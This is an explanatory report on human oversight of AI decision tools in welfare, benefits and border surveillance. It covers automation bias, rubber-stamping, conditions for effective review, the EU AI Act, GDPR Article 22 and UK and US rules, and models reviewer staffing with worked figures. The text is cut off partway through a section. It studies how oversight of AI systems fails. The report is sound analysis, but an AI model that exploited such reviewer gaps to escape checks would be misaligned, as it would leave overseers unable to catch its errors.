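# Human-in-the-loop requirements where the supervising institution lacks capacity to supervise

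## What is a human-in-the-loop requirement, and what does a reviewer need?

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person must review, or be able to change, the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before or after that output affects someone. Legislators apply such rules to software that helps decide who gets welfare payments, medical treatment, credit or a job. The European Union's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation both contain them. Legislators hope that reviewers will catch the system's mistakes, but whether they do depends a good deal on the conditions they work under.

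Suppose a benefits officer starts the morning with sixty applications for food aid in the queue. Software has already marked the next one as a probable error, because the wages on record are higher than those the applicant declared, and it recommends holding the payment. The officer has to sign either way, but can accept the recommendation with one click or first read the payslips, call the employer and find out whether the job ended in March.

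Michigan uses software called MiCARA to check applications to SNAP, the federal food-aid programme that supports about 36 million Americans. The software uses AI and fixed rules to look for errors before staff approve the applications. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that MiCARA ran 17,500 checks in three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 per check. State officials have not disclosed how often it wrongly flags a case. A spokesperson for the state's health department said that the eligibility specialist, "not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision". The US Department of Veterans Affairs has said that AI will not replace its claims processors, but Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reported that a member of Congress had heard from staff about tools producing incorrect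 information. Reviewers with a full queue of cases are also realistic, since Scripps News' *Trump-backed SNAP changes lead to sharp cuts in food assistance* (2026) lists administrative backlogs among the reasons millions of people lost SNAP benefits.

### Who reviews, and when

The reviewer is the person who checks the system's outputs. The deployer is the body that uses the system under its own authority, and the provider is the body that develops it and supplies it under its own name. In Nevada, for instance, the state is the deployer and the software company SAS is the provider. The state paid about $1 million for a SAS product that gives each SNAP case a risk score so that staff can start with the cases most likely to contain mistakes.

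A rule can involve the reviewer at different points. Under prior approval, nothing takes effect until the reviewer agrees, as with the food-aid officer. Under monitoring, the system acts by itself while a reviewer watches and can step in or stop it, like the safety driver in a self-driving car. Under review on request, the decision takes effect first, and a person reviews it only if someone contests it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual terms: a human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" monitors and intervenes, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Strictly, only prior approval puts a human in the loop, but the term is also used loosely for any rule that lets a person change the result.

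These arrangements make very different demands on staff. Prior approval takes time for every case. Monitoring takes sustained attention to a process in which little happens, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people are poorly suited to that. Review on request seems to take little staff time because most people never ask for it. But it leaves applicants to spot errors, and they may not know that software played any part. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, raises this problem in its briefing on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025).

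### Overrides, rubber stamps and automation bias

An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's recommendation. Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without examining them, and it can be hard to distinguish from careful review in the records. If the software is right in 97 cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer approves 97 and a rubber-stamper approves 100. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) makes the general point that a high approval rate can come from a good model or from ceremonial review, and that the two should not be confused.

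A reviewer who reads the file in good faith can also go wrong through automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two resulting errors. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag (errors of omission), and they act on incorrect advice (errors of commission). In the food-aid office, an officer makes an error of omission when the software passes a file that leaves a child out of the household and the officer passes it too. The officer makes an error of commission when the software treats last year's job as current income and the officer stops the payment, even though the dismissal letter is in the same folder.

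Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that automation bias is especially likely when a system performs well, because people then have a rational reason to turn their attention to other work. If nothing bad follows for a while, this becomes a habit. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, the bias is even more likely with a heavy workload, a complicated task and a short deadline, all of which are present in most benefits offices. The effect can be large. In the experiment behind *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, incorrect software support raised prescribing errors by 86.6%. The AI Act mentions automation bias by name, but its requirement is modest. As Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) observe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, providers must supply high-risk systems, the category with the heaviest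 duties, in a way that enables reviewers to "remain aware" of the tendency.

### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They propose four conditions for a person to do this reliably, each necessary and all together sufficient.

The reviewer must have causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A reviewer has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options if the stop button doesn't work or nobody in the office acts on the reviewer's objections. The reviewer must also have epistemic access, which means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The third requirement is self-control, the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it through.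 Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Finally, the reviewer must have fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to the other interests at stake.

The first three conditions make up what Sterz and colleagues mean by moral responsibility, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Their argument is conceptual, and no experiment supports the claim that the list is complete. The conditions also come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each is enough for a particular job, so the definition does not determine a staffing level.

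It does help show what a deployer's resources are for. A welfare department can give its officers time, training, access to records and permission to disagree, but it can't give them epistemic access directly. The table matches these resources to the conditions, using the imagined food-aid office as an example.

| What the deployer supplies | Condition it mainly serves | What happens without it |
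|---|---|---|
| Time | Epistemic access and self-control | The officer has two minutes for a file that takes twenty to read, and signs before reaching the payslips. |
| Expertise | Epistemic access | The officer reads the payslips but doesn't know the rule on seasonal work, so the software's mistake looks correct. |
| Information | Epistemic access | The screen shows a high risk score and nothing about the records that produced it. |
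| Authority | Causal power | The officer knows that the flag is wrong, but only a manager can release the payment, and the manager never does. |

The fit is loose, since extreme time pressure can also take away causal power if the chance to override closes before anyone can use it. More seriously, no row covers fitting intentions, and an officer with all four resources may still have no wish to find errors. Kasneci and Kasneci list incentives alongside time, expertise, evidence and authority, and SNAP is a good example of why incentives belong there. Most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay part of the benefit costs themselves. A finance expert whom Blake quotes pointed out that the main rate leaves out people who qualified and were wrongly refused. An office judged by that rate gives its staff good reason to act on a flag and little reason to question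 one that ends in a refusal. Good job design can help a little. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work makes the right intentions more likely, but concedes that designers can't stop a reviewer with bad ones.

It can be unclear whether a failure is one of authority or intention. Suppose the officer may override, but each override requires a written justification and brings a comment from the supervisor about the weekly count. Under the definitions of Sterz and colleagues, overriding is unattractive but still a real option, so the officer keeps causal power and the failure lies in what the officer is willing to do. The EDPS adopts the four conditions but replaces self-control with "agency", which it says reviewers can exercise only if they don't fear consequences from their employer for overriding. On this reading, authority includes protection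 for the person who uses it. The EDPS's version seems more useful for judging a public body, because it places the fault with whoever set the penalty.

### "Meaningful", "effective" and twelve assumptions

Sterz and colleagues treat "meaningful" and "effective" oversight as synonyms, but the EDPS distinguishes them. It calls oversight meaningful when a person takes an active part that improves the system's decisions and has the standing to monitor the system in substance, not just as a formality. It calls oversight effective when the person's involvement has a tangible good result, above all preventing or reducing harm. A radiologist who has ample time and full authority, and who works carefully but still misses the tumours that the software missed, would provide meaningful oversight that is not very effective. The definitions overlap, since meaningful oversight already includes improving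 decisions. The EDPS also states that it is not interpreting the law, so its wording doesn't settle what a court would accept as meaningful human involvement, the legal standard that separates real review from a formality.

Most of the briefing covers twelve assumptions about oversight that the EDPS considers flawed. Two concern the technology. One is that a system will only meet conditions its designers anticipated, and the other is that it will pass unusual cases to a human. A short-staffed office may be relying on the second, hoping to review only the files the software flags. But a system can register high uncertainty and still proceed, unless its designers have given it a rule for stopping.

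Seven more concern how people and machines work together: that automation doesn't affect human judgement, that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it, that this person has the authority to depart from the recommendation, that they have the tools to do so, that a human and a machine together do better than either alone, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a poor system. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to presume that the decision is automated and to organise their oversight accordingly. That would cover many offices where a person signs every file. The EDPS cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, as an example of oversight used to compensate for a weak product. The provider expected doctors to catch unsafe suggestions, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding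 to challenge them.

The last three are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and have fitting intentions. On ability, the EDPS cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who noticed in 1983 that organisations install automation because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. She concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

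"Flawed" here has to mean unsafe to take for granted, because the EDPS lists faith in explanations among the flawed assumptions but later recommends that systems explain their decisions. It does both because explanations help in some tasks and encourage overreliance in others. Its cases are illustrations, several of them from press reports, and its account of Watson relies on a Medium blog post. These cases show that an assumption can fail, but not how often.

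### Why the institution is the unit to examine

The officer in the food-aid office controls almost none of this. Managers decide how many files each person clears in a day, whom to hire and how to train them, which software to buy, and what happens to someone who disagrees with it. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight. Ten concern the technical design or the working environment, and of the six they class as individual, training and exhaustion also depend largely on the employer. When the employer doesn't provide the right conditions, Kasneci and Kasneci call the result "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer is formally present but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. They treat this as a failure of organisational control, and add that a recorded human review may then provide little evidence that the organisation could have detected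 or stopped a harmful course of events.

Reviewing one case at a time also doesn't reveal every error. An officer who sees the software misread a seasonal worker's income can correct that file, but somebody else has to notice that the software makes the same mistake in thousands of files. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into three layers: real-time review of single outputs, systemic review by people who watch aggregate behaviour and can redesign or retrain the system, and compliance review by people who enforce legal and contractual duties. People in different layers have to share information, and adding more people doesn't guarantee that they will. In a hiring case that Gaube and colleagues worked through, naming two overseers created a risk that neither would take responsibility.

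If the reviewer is the only safeguard, the reviewer is also the obvious person to blame when it fails. The EDPS borrows the researcher Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. In the study reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crash felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants who had one. The study only shows how people feel, but it is consistent with the argument of Sterz and colleagues that someone without causal power, knowledge or self-control isn't morally responsible for the outcome. They warn against applying their concept directly to law. Their argument still raises doubts about Michigan's assurance that its eligibility specialists are responsible for every decision, because whether they are morally responsible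 depends partly on what the state gives them to work with.

Individual reviewers still matter. A biased reviewer can override good recommendations in a well-run office, and an experienced one will sometimes catch a serious error in a badly run office. But a legal duty that covers thousands of decisions can't depend on who happens to be on shift. The relevant measure is reviewer capacity, which is the time, expertise, information and authority that a deployer makes available for review. A low-capacity institution is a deployer with less reviewer capacity than its review duty requires, regardless of how rich its country is. A large American state agency with a hiring freeze may be a low-capacity institution, and a small rural clinic that runs a single narrow system under two experienced doctors may have all the capacity it needs.

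## What do the laws demand of reviewers and of the bodies that employ them?

The main laws fall well short of guaranteeing reviewer capacity. They usually mention expertise and authority in general terms and leave the deployer to find the time and money. A law that did guarantee it would set a minimum time per case, the training a reviewer needs, the power to reverse a decision, a budget for staff, and a regular check on whether reviewers catch mistakes.

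*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 documents that require or recommend human review of algorithms in government. Twenty-three were passed or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned disputed risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Green sorted them by central principle: twenty, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise that an official must keep discretion over the outcome, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green found the documents by searching recent legislation, academic articles and news stories, so the counts describe that collection, not the law worldwide. The collection also predates the final text of the EU AI Act.

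Read literally, a restriction on solely automated decisions requires only that a person take part, while a rule about discretion requires that the person be free to disagree. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, it relied on the judges' discretion over how to use the score in each case. The Indiana Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in 2010. But discretion gives judges the authority to disregard the score, and they may still not know when it is wrong.

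The word "meaningful" is meant to fix this. Green found no precise or detailed definition of it in the seven documents, but did find three common elements. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to override the system, must understand how it reaches its outputs, and must weigh those outputs against everything else that bears on the case. These elements cover expertise, authority and information, but not the time a reviewer needs to read the whole file. One could say that the duty implies enough time, but a finance department can't easily budget for a requirement that is only implied.

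Bills in American legislatures vary even more. According to *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, an overview from the Social Science Research Council, some would prohibit businesses from "solely relying" on AI, and others would make a human the "final" decision-maker. Others call for "significant oversight" or "affirmative review". It is often unclear whether a person must be involved from the start or only when someone appeals.

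### The AI Act: what the provider must build

The AI Act divides the work of human oversight between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the European Union's July 2026 amendments left Article 14 unchanged.

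Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable reviewers to do. If the food-aid office were in the EU, the officer would have to be able to understand what the software can and can't do, such as that it handles seasonal wages badly, and to monitor it well enough to notice when it behaves oddly (point (a)). Point (b) requires only that the officer be able to stay aware of automation bias. Under point (c), the officer must be able to interpret the output correctly, including what a risk score of 80 does and doesn't mean. Under point (d), the officer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under point (e), the officer must be able to intervene, or to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

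Points (a) to (c) are about expertise and information, and the last two are about the technical side of authority. A provider can put an override button on the screen, but it can't prevent a manager from reprimanding the officer who presses it. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify the whole list. None of the five points mentions time, so a provider could satisfy all of them with a well-designed screen and an excellent manual, then sell the system to an office whose staff have no time to read the manual.

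Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the computing power and hardware the system needs, its expected lifetime, and the maintenance it requires. They must also describe the human oversight measures, but the provider has no express duty to estimate how much staff time those measures will take. A welfare office could therefore read the instructions and still not know how many officers to hire.

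The rules on proof have a similar gap. Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system against measures and thresholds set in advance, and Article 15 requires them to declare its accuracy, but no matching provision requires anyone to find out how often a reviewer notices that the system is wrong. A demanding regulator might still infer such a duty, since Article 14 uses the word "effectively" and Article 9 requires providers to consider what knowledge and training they can expect of a deployer. It would be hard to show that people can effectively oversee a system without ever watching them try. But a provider could dispute that inference, because the Act does not state the duty explicitly.

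The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it, and under Article 12 the system must be able to log who they were. But the two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exemption removes much of the protection the rule seems to offer.

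### The AI Act: what the deployer must supply

Article 26(2) is the closest the Act comes to requiring reviewer capacity. According to the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act doesn't define "support", but the word could reasonably include time, access to records and a colleague to consult. Since "necessary" presumably means necessary for effective oversight, a deployer whose reviewers can't keep up with their cases would arguably be in breach.

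Article 26(3) makes this less certain. It provides that the duty does not affect the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when it carries out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. This could mean that staffing is left to the deployer or, more strictly, that the deployer may choose how to resource the measures but not whether to. The strict reading seems to fit the text better, because the freedom exists for the purpose of implementing the measures, and an office with too few people to implement them isn't using it for that purpose. Even on that reading, someone has to decide how many people are too few, and the provider's instructions, which are the natural place to look, need not contain a figure.

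Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. In a small office, this work may fall to the same few people who review the cases.

The July 2026 amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), weakened a separate duty on training. The old Article 4 applied to AI systems generally and required providers and deployers to ensure, to their best extent, that staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The Commission had wanted to drop the direct duty. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been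 published* (2026), a law firm's account of the negotiations, credits the European Parliament with saving the softer version. "Sufficient" was vague, but it described what staff knew. An office can now probably comply by running a course, even if staff learn little from it. In return, the Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, which may help small deployers more than the old wording did.

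The Article 26(2) duty to appoint competent and trained reviewers for high-risk systems survives, but it doesn't apply yet. The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, migration and access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Commission had proposed to make the start depend on whether technical standards and other compliance tools were available, but the Council and Parliament preferred fixed dates. The duties will therefore begin even if the standards that should give deployers more concrete guidance than the word "effectively" are late. Until then, a benefits office in the EU works mainly under the softened literacy duty and data protection law.

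### Data protection law and the word "solely"

The data protection rule is much older than the AI Act. In 1978 France barred courts from basing decisions that assess a person's behaviour solely on automated processing. A 1995 European directive made this a general right, which Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has continued since May 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out that the article covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a social benefit. Such a decision is allowed only if a contract makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the deployer relies on contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result.

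Article 22 sets no standard for the reviewer, but guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". According to Green's summary, the reviewer also needs the competence and authority to override the system and must consider all the relevant information. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), repeats the guidelines' warning that an organisation can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Guidelines don't bind courts as legislation does, but a regulator that follows them will not accept a reviewer's signature alone as evidence of human involvement.

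The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 when the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it, even if a bank employee makes the final choice. This is awkward for understaffed deployers, because reviewers with less time are likely to lean more on the score, which makes it more likely to count legally as the decision. The judgment also makes the legal position depend on what reviewers actually do, so somebody has to collect evidence of that. The case concerned a company that sells scores to others. When an agency produces a score for its own staff, the usual question is still whether their review was meaningful.

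Regulators enforce the rule, at least in clear cases. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million for how it deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. The fine was based on Article 22 and on Article 13, which covers informing people, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber said it would appeal. Because the authority objected to the computer deciding on its own, the case gives little guidance on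 how much a human reviewer must do.

### The United Kingdom after February 2026

The UK moved away from the EU's model on 5 February 2026, when its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now make significant decisions by automated means if they provide safeguards, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Under Article 22C, they must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

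Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the Article 22C safeguards don't extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even when AI materially influences the outcome. The food-aid applicant therefore has a claim to all of these safeguards if the officer's review doesn't count as meaningful, and to none of them if it does.

In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, applies the test to recruitment. It counts a hiring manager who makes the final decision on each candidate as meaningfully involved, but not people who only help to design or configure the scoring model. The ICO also expects human involvement for every candidate, "not just those who score highly". Suppose an employer has 2,000 applicants but time to read only 100 applications. If it reads the top 100 and lets the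 software reject everyone else, 1,900 people have received an automated decision and should get the safeguards. This is the closest the UK rules come to requiring enough reviewers for the caseload, but the employer still has the lawful alternative of admitting that the other decisions are automated.

Public authorities also have a common law duty to inform themselves properly before they decide. The duty comes from the *Tameside* case of 1976, in which a minister ordered a council to go ahead with a school reorganisation that its newly elected members had dropped. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and the minister doubted that the council could select pupils for its grammar schools in time, but had never established whether it could do so without them. Huq argues that when officials rely on AI, a reasonable inquiry should also cover whether the system is suitable and reliable. That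 would place part of the responsibility on the institution before reviewers begin considering cases.

The duty to make inquiries may not be a heavy burden. Courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, even if further inquiry would have been sensible. The administrative lawyer Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard can adapt, because a system's reliability becomes more important to a rational decision as the authority relies on it more. Both are arguing about how courts should treat AI. An authority could also learn a great deal about its software without asking whether its staff can spot the software's errors.

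Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a stricter view of reviewers in September 2026, concluding that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop isn't enough. According to Crick's summary in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee's test is that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. As summarised, the test doesn't mention time, but Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must have permission and practical power to act on that view within the time available.

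In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights also objected that technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm. Its 20 recommendations, as described in Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026), include prior approval for high-risk systems and due diligence duties for everyone in the supply chain, each according to its role. These would help a small council more than another instruction to supervise carefully, because some faults would have to be found before the system reached its staff. So far they are only proposals. The government had two months to respond, and the campaign group Privacy International reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments.

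### How the wording spread

Other legislatures have copied the GDPR's wording. In Green's survey of the law as of 2022, Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa prohibited solely automated decisions by default. Brazil, Bahrain, Uganda and Québec didn't prohibit them but protected the people they affected. South Africa passed its law in 2013, after the draft GDPR had come out, and most of it took effect in 2020. Most of the laws in this group explicitly give people a right to human intervention after the decision, but those of Mauritius and South Africa do not.

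If a rule names no resources, legislators can adopt it without working out how many officials it would take to comply. Kenya's legislators could do so in 2019, when they enacted much the same restriction that applies in Germany, and Europe's legislators had not worked it out either. There is a case for leaving staffing unspecified, because a ratio written for a German ministry might suit a Ugandan one badly, and a word such as "meaningful" lets each country decide what to expect of its own administration. But this only helps if a regulator or court then decides what the rule requires, and an administration with few reviewers may also have few inspectors.

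Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal agencies and grades decisions by their likely impact. In the 2021 version that Green examined, decisions with a high or very high impact must have "specific human intervention points", and a human must make the final decision. The demand for reviewers therefore rises with the potential harm, which is a sensible way to allocate scarce staff. But the rule is still about who decides, so an official who accepts every recommendation has formally made every final decision.

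In July 2025, California's privacy regulator finalised the state's own rules on "automated decisionmaking technology". Another state office approved them that September, and the duties apply from 1 January 2027.

### When a reviewer takes a system outside the rule

Many of these laws attach duties to systems that decide and lighter duties, or none, to systems that advise. An office that can't keep up with its cases then has three options. It can openly let the software decide and pay for the notices, representations and appeals that the law requires. It can hire enough officers to review the cases properly. Or it can have one officer approve whatever arrives and describe the result as human decision-making, which avoids both costs if nobody looks closely.

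Green argues that Article 22 and similar laws, read literally, accept any nominal human involvement, and so may give deployers a reason to introduce superficial review. Green also notes that in most government algorithms used in high-stakes fields such as criminal justice and child welfare, a person already makes the final decision, so restrictions on "solely" automated decisions don't cover many of the systems people worry about. The temptation to add superficial review is presumably greatest for institutions that lack the capacity for real review. The applicant may then end up worse off than under open automation, where they could demand that a human look at the case, because once an officer has signed the refusal they may be told that a human already has. The European guidelines and the ICO's position are meant to prevent this, but they work only as far as regulators can tell real review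 from a formality.

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to apply safeguards to "high-impact" AI. The safeguards include an impact assessment, adequate training for the people involved, a chance to appeal and a way for the public to comment, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that this definition lets an agency avoid the safeguards by saying that a person makes the final decision.

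Froude, who works for the advocacy group Democracy Forward, cites the Department of Homeland Security as an example. The memorandum presumes certain uses of AI to be high-impact, but the department's latest inventory of AI systems listed several such tools as not high-impact, on the grounds that the department did not fully rely on their outputs when it made decisions or took action. One of them is the Autonomous Surveillance Tower, made by the defence company Anduril, which watches the border, judges whether a moving object is likely to be a person, and alerts agents. The department says the tower is not high-impact because it only signals that something "it was trained to detect" is there.

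The department's position has some basis, because an agent who responds to an alert can see whether anyone is there, and any arrest depends on what the agent finds. One of Froude's two replies is that people can't unsee an AI's output, so it always becomes part of the basis for what they do next. This reply seems too broad. If any influence were enough, every tool an official consulted would be high-impact, and the word "principal" would be redundant.

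The other reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on psychology. Agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go, and an encounter with armed agents can itself have a significant effect on someone. The department considers the arrest, which does involve human judgement, but Froude considers the earlier decision to send agents to a particular place, and the alert looks very much like a principal basis for that decision. The memorandum's wording also favours Froude, because "a" principal basis allows for more than one, and an agency can rely mainly on an output without relying on it entirely. On the reasons Froude quotes, the tower's classification is hard to defend.

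The department justifies not applying a set of safeguards by citing the people who act on the outputs. One of those safeguards is adequate training for these same people, so an agency with poorly trained reviewers can use their existence to avoid the duty to train them.

The AI Act has a similar but narrower exemption. Under Article 6(3), a system in one of the listed high-risk fields is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This can cover a tool that only does preparatory work or improves something a human has already finished. The provider makes this assessment, but must document it and register the system. However, a system in these fields that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics or behaviour, always counts as high-risk. A provider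 therefore couldn't take software that scores individual welfare applicants for fraud out of the high-risk category by adding a reviewer. Software that only sorts incoming documents for a welfare officer might qualify for the exemption.

Compared by what they require for review, the provisions name expertise and authority fairly often. None of them names time.

| Provision | Time | Expertise | Authority | Money or staffing | Proof that review works |
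|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not named, unless "support" includes it | Necessary competence and training | Necessary authority, with the means to override or stop the system | Two people for biometric matches, with exemptions; otherwise left to the deployer | Tests of the system only |
| GDPR, Article 22 with its guidelines | Not named | Competence to override | Authority to override | Not named | No test of reviewers |
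| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Not named | Left to the word "meaningful" | Left to the word "meaningful" | Not named | No test of reviewers |
| US memorandum M-25-21, safeguards that Froude lists | Not named | Adequate training | Not named | Not named | Impact assessment of the system |
| Canada's directive, clause on high-impact decisions (2021) | Not named | Not named | A human makes the final decision | Not named | Not named |

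## How much reviewer time does case-by-case review take?

Even without a legal minimum, a deployer can work out how many minutes it has for each case. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the constraint as an inequality. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a month, L the reviewer time that one output takes at the depth the institution requires, and C the reviewer time available. Reviewers can examine everything properly only if

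V × L ≤ C.

The coverage ratio, C/(VL), is the available time divided by the time needed. When it drops below one, either some outputs get no review or each gets a less thorough one. Either way, the detection rate d, the share of all wrong outputs in the caseload that reviewers recognise as wrong, falls. If a share p of outputs is wrong, Vp(1−d) errors get through each month.

The institution sees only the errors that its reviewers catch, which number Vpd. That number falls as review gets worse, so a manager who tracks it may conclude that the software has improved.

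### A benefits office with 20 reviewers

Suppose a benefits office receives 12,000 AI recommendations a month, and its managers think a proper review takes 30 minutes. That comes to 6,000 hours of work. The office has 20 reviewers with 120 hours a month each, or 2,400 hours, so its coverage ratio is 0.4. If the reviewers look at every case, they have 12 minutes for each. The office would need 50 reviewers to give every case the full 30 minutes.

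Suppose also that the software is wrong in 5% of cases, which makes 600 wrong outputs a month. The number that reviewers miss depends on their detection rate. This example assumes that a reviewer recognises 70% of wrong outputs when spending 30 minutes on each case and 40% when spending 12 minutes.

| How the office reviews | Hours used | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, 30 minutes each | 6,000 (it has 2,400) | 420 | 180 |
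| All cases, 12 minutes each | 2,400 | 240 | 360 |
| A random 40% of cases, 30 minutes each | 2,400 | 168 | 432 |

Of the 432 errors in the last row, reviewers miss 72 in the 4,800 cases they read, and the other 360 are in the 7,200 cases that nobody reads.

On these numbers, rushing every case catches more errors than reviewing some cases properly, but this depends on the assumed 40% detection rate for hurried reviews. Rushing catches more only if that rate is above 28%, the share of errors found by reviewing 40% of cases properly (0.4 × 0.7). If, as *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) assumes, each extra minute of checking finds the same fraction of the remaining errors, a reviewer who finds 70% in 30 minutes would find 38% in 12, which is close to the assumed 40%. But this leaves out the time it takes to open the file and work out who lives in the household. If that takes more than about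 five minutes per review, the office catches more errors by reviewing fewer cases properly than by rushing them all.

The office may still prefer to rush through every file. If nobody reads 7,200 of them, those decisions are solely automated, and data protection law restricts such decisions or requires safeguards for them. Spending twelve minutes on each file at least lets the office argue that a person took part. If the office reviews only some of the files, it could pick those most likely to be wrong instead of drawing them at random, and might then do better than in either of the last two rows.

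The formula counts only the errors that reviewers miss, but reviewers can also introduce new ones. The software gets 11,400 cases right each month. If hurried reviewers wrongly overrode 1% of those, another 114 people would get the wrong result each month.

The 30 minutes per case matter as much as the number of staff. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes a state where experienced caseworkers double-checked food-aid cases before payment. They spent under 5 minutes on a case when they looked only for income errors, and timing exercises suggested about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. The paper's simulation assumes that checking each part of a case takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of finding the errors in it, so checking all twelve parts would take two hours. The imagined office would need 9 reviewers at 5 minutes per case and 200 at two hours.

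A deployer can therefore satisfy the inequality without hiring anyone, by defining review as a quicker check. Checking only income may be sensible if most errors are in the income figures. But the reviewer won't notice a child missing from the household, and the detection rate for the whole case will be lower than it appears from the office's records. Chohlas-Wood's caseworkers were also checking their colleagues' decisions, and working out why a model produced a particular score may take longer. Chohlas-Wood says states generally lack the staff to do even these short checks on every case.

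### When the caseload grows

Hiring can close the gap if the caseload stays the same. Naito's main result is that if the load, V × L, grows by a fixed percentage every year while the institution adds the same number of reviewer hours every year, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start.

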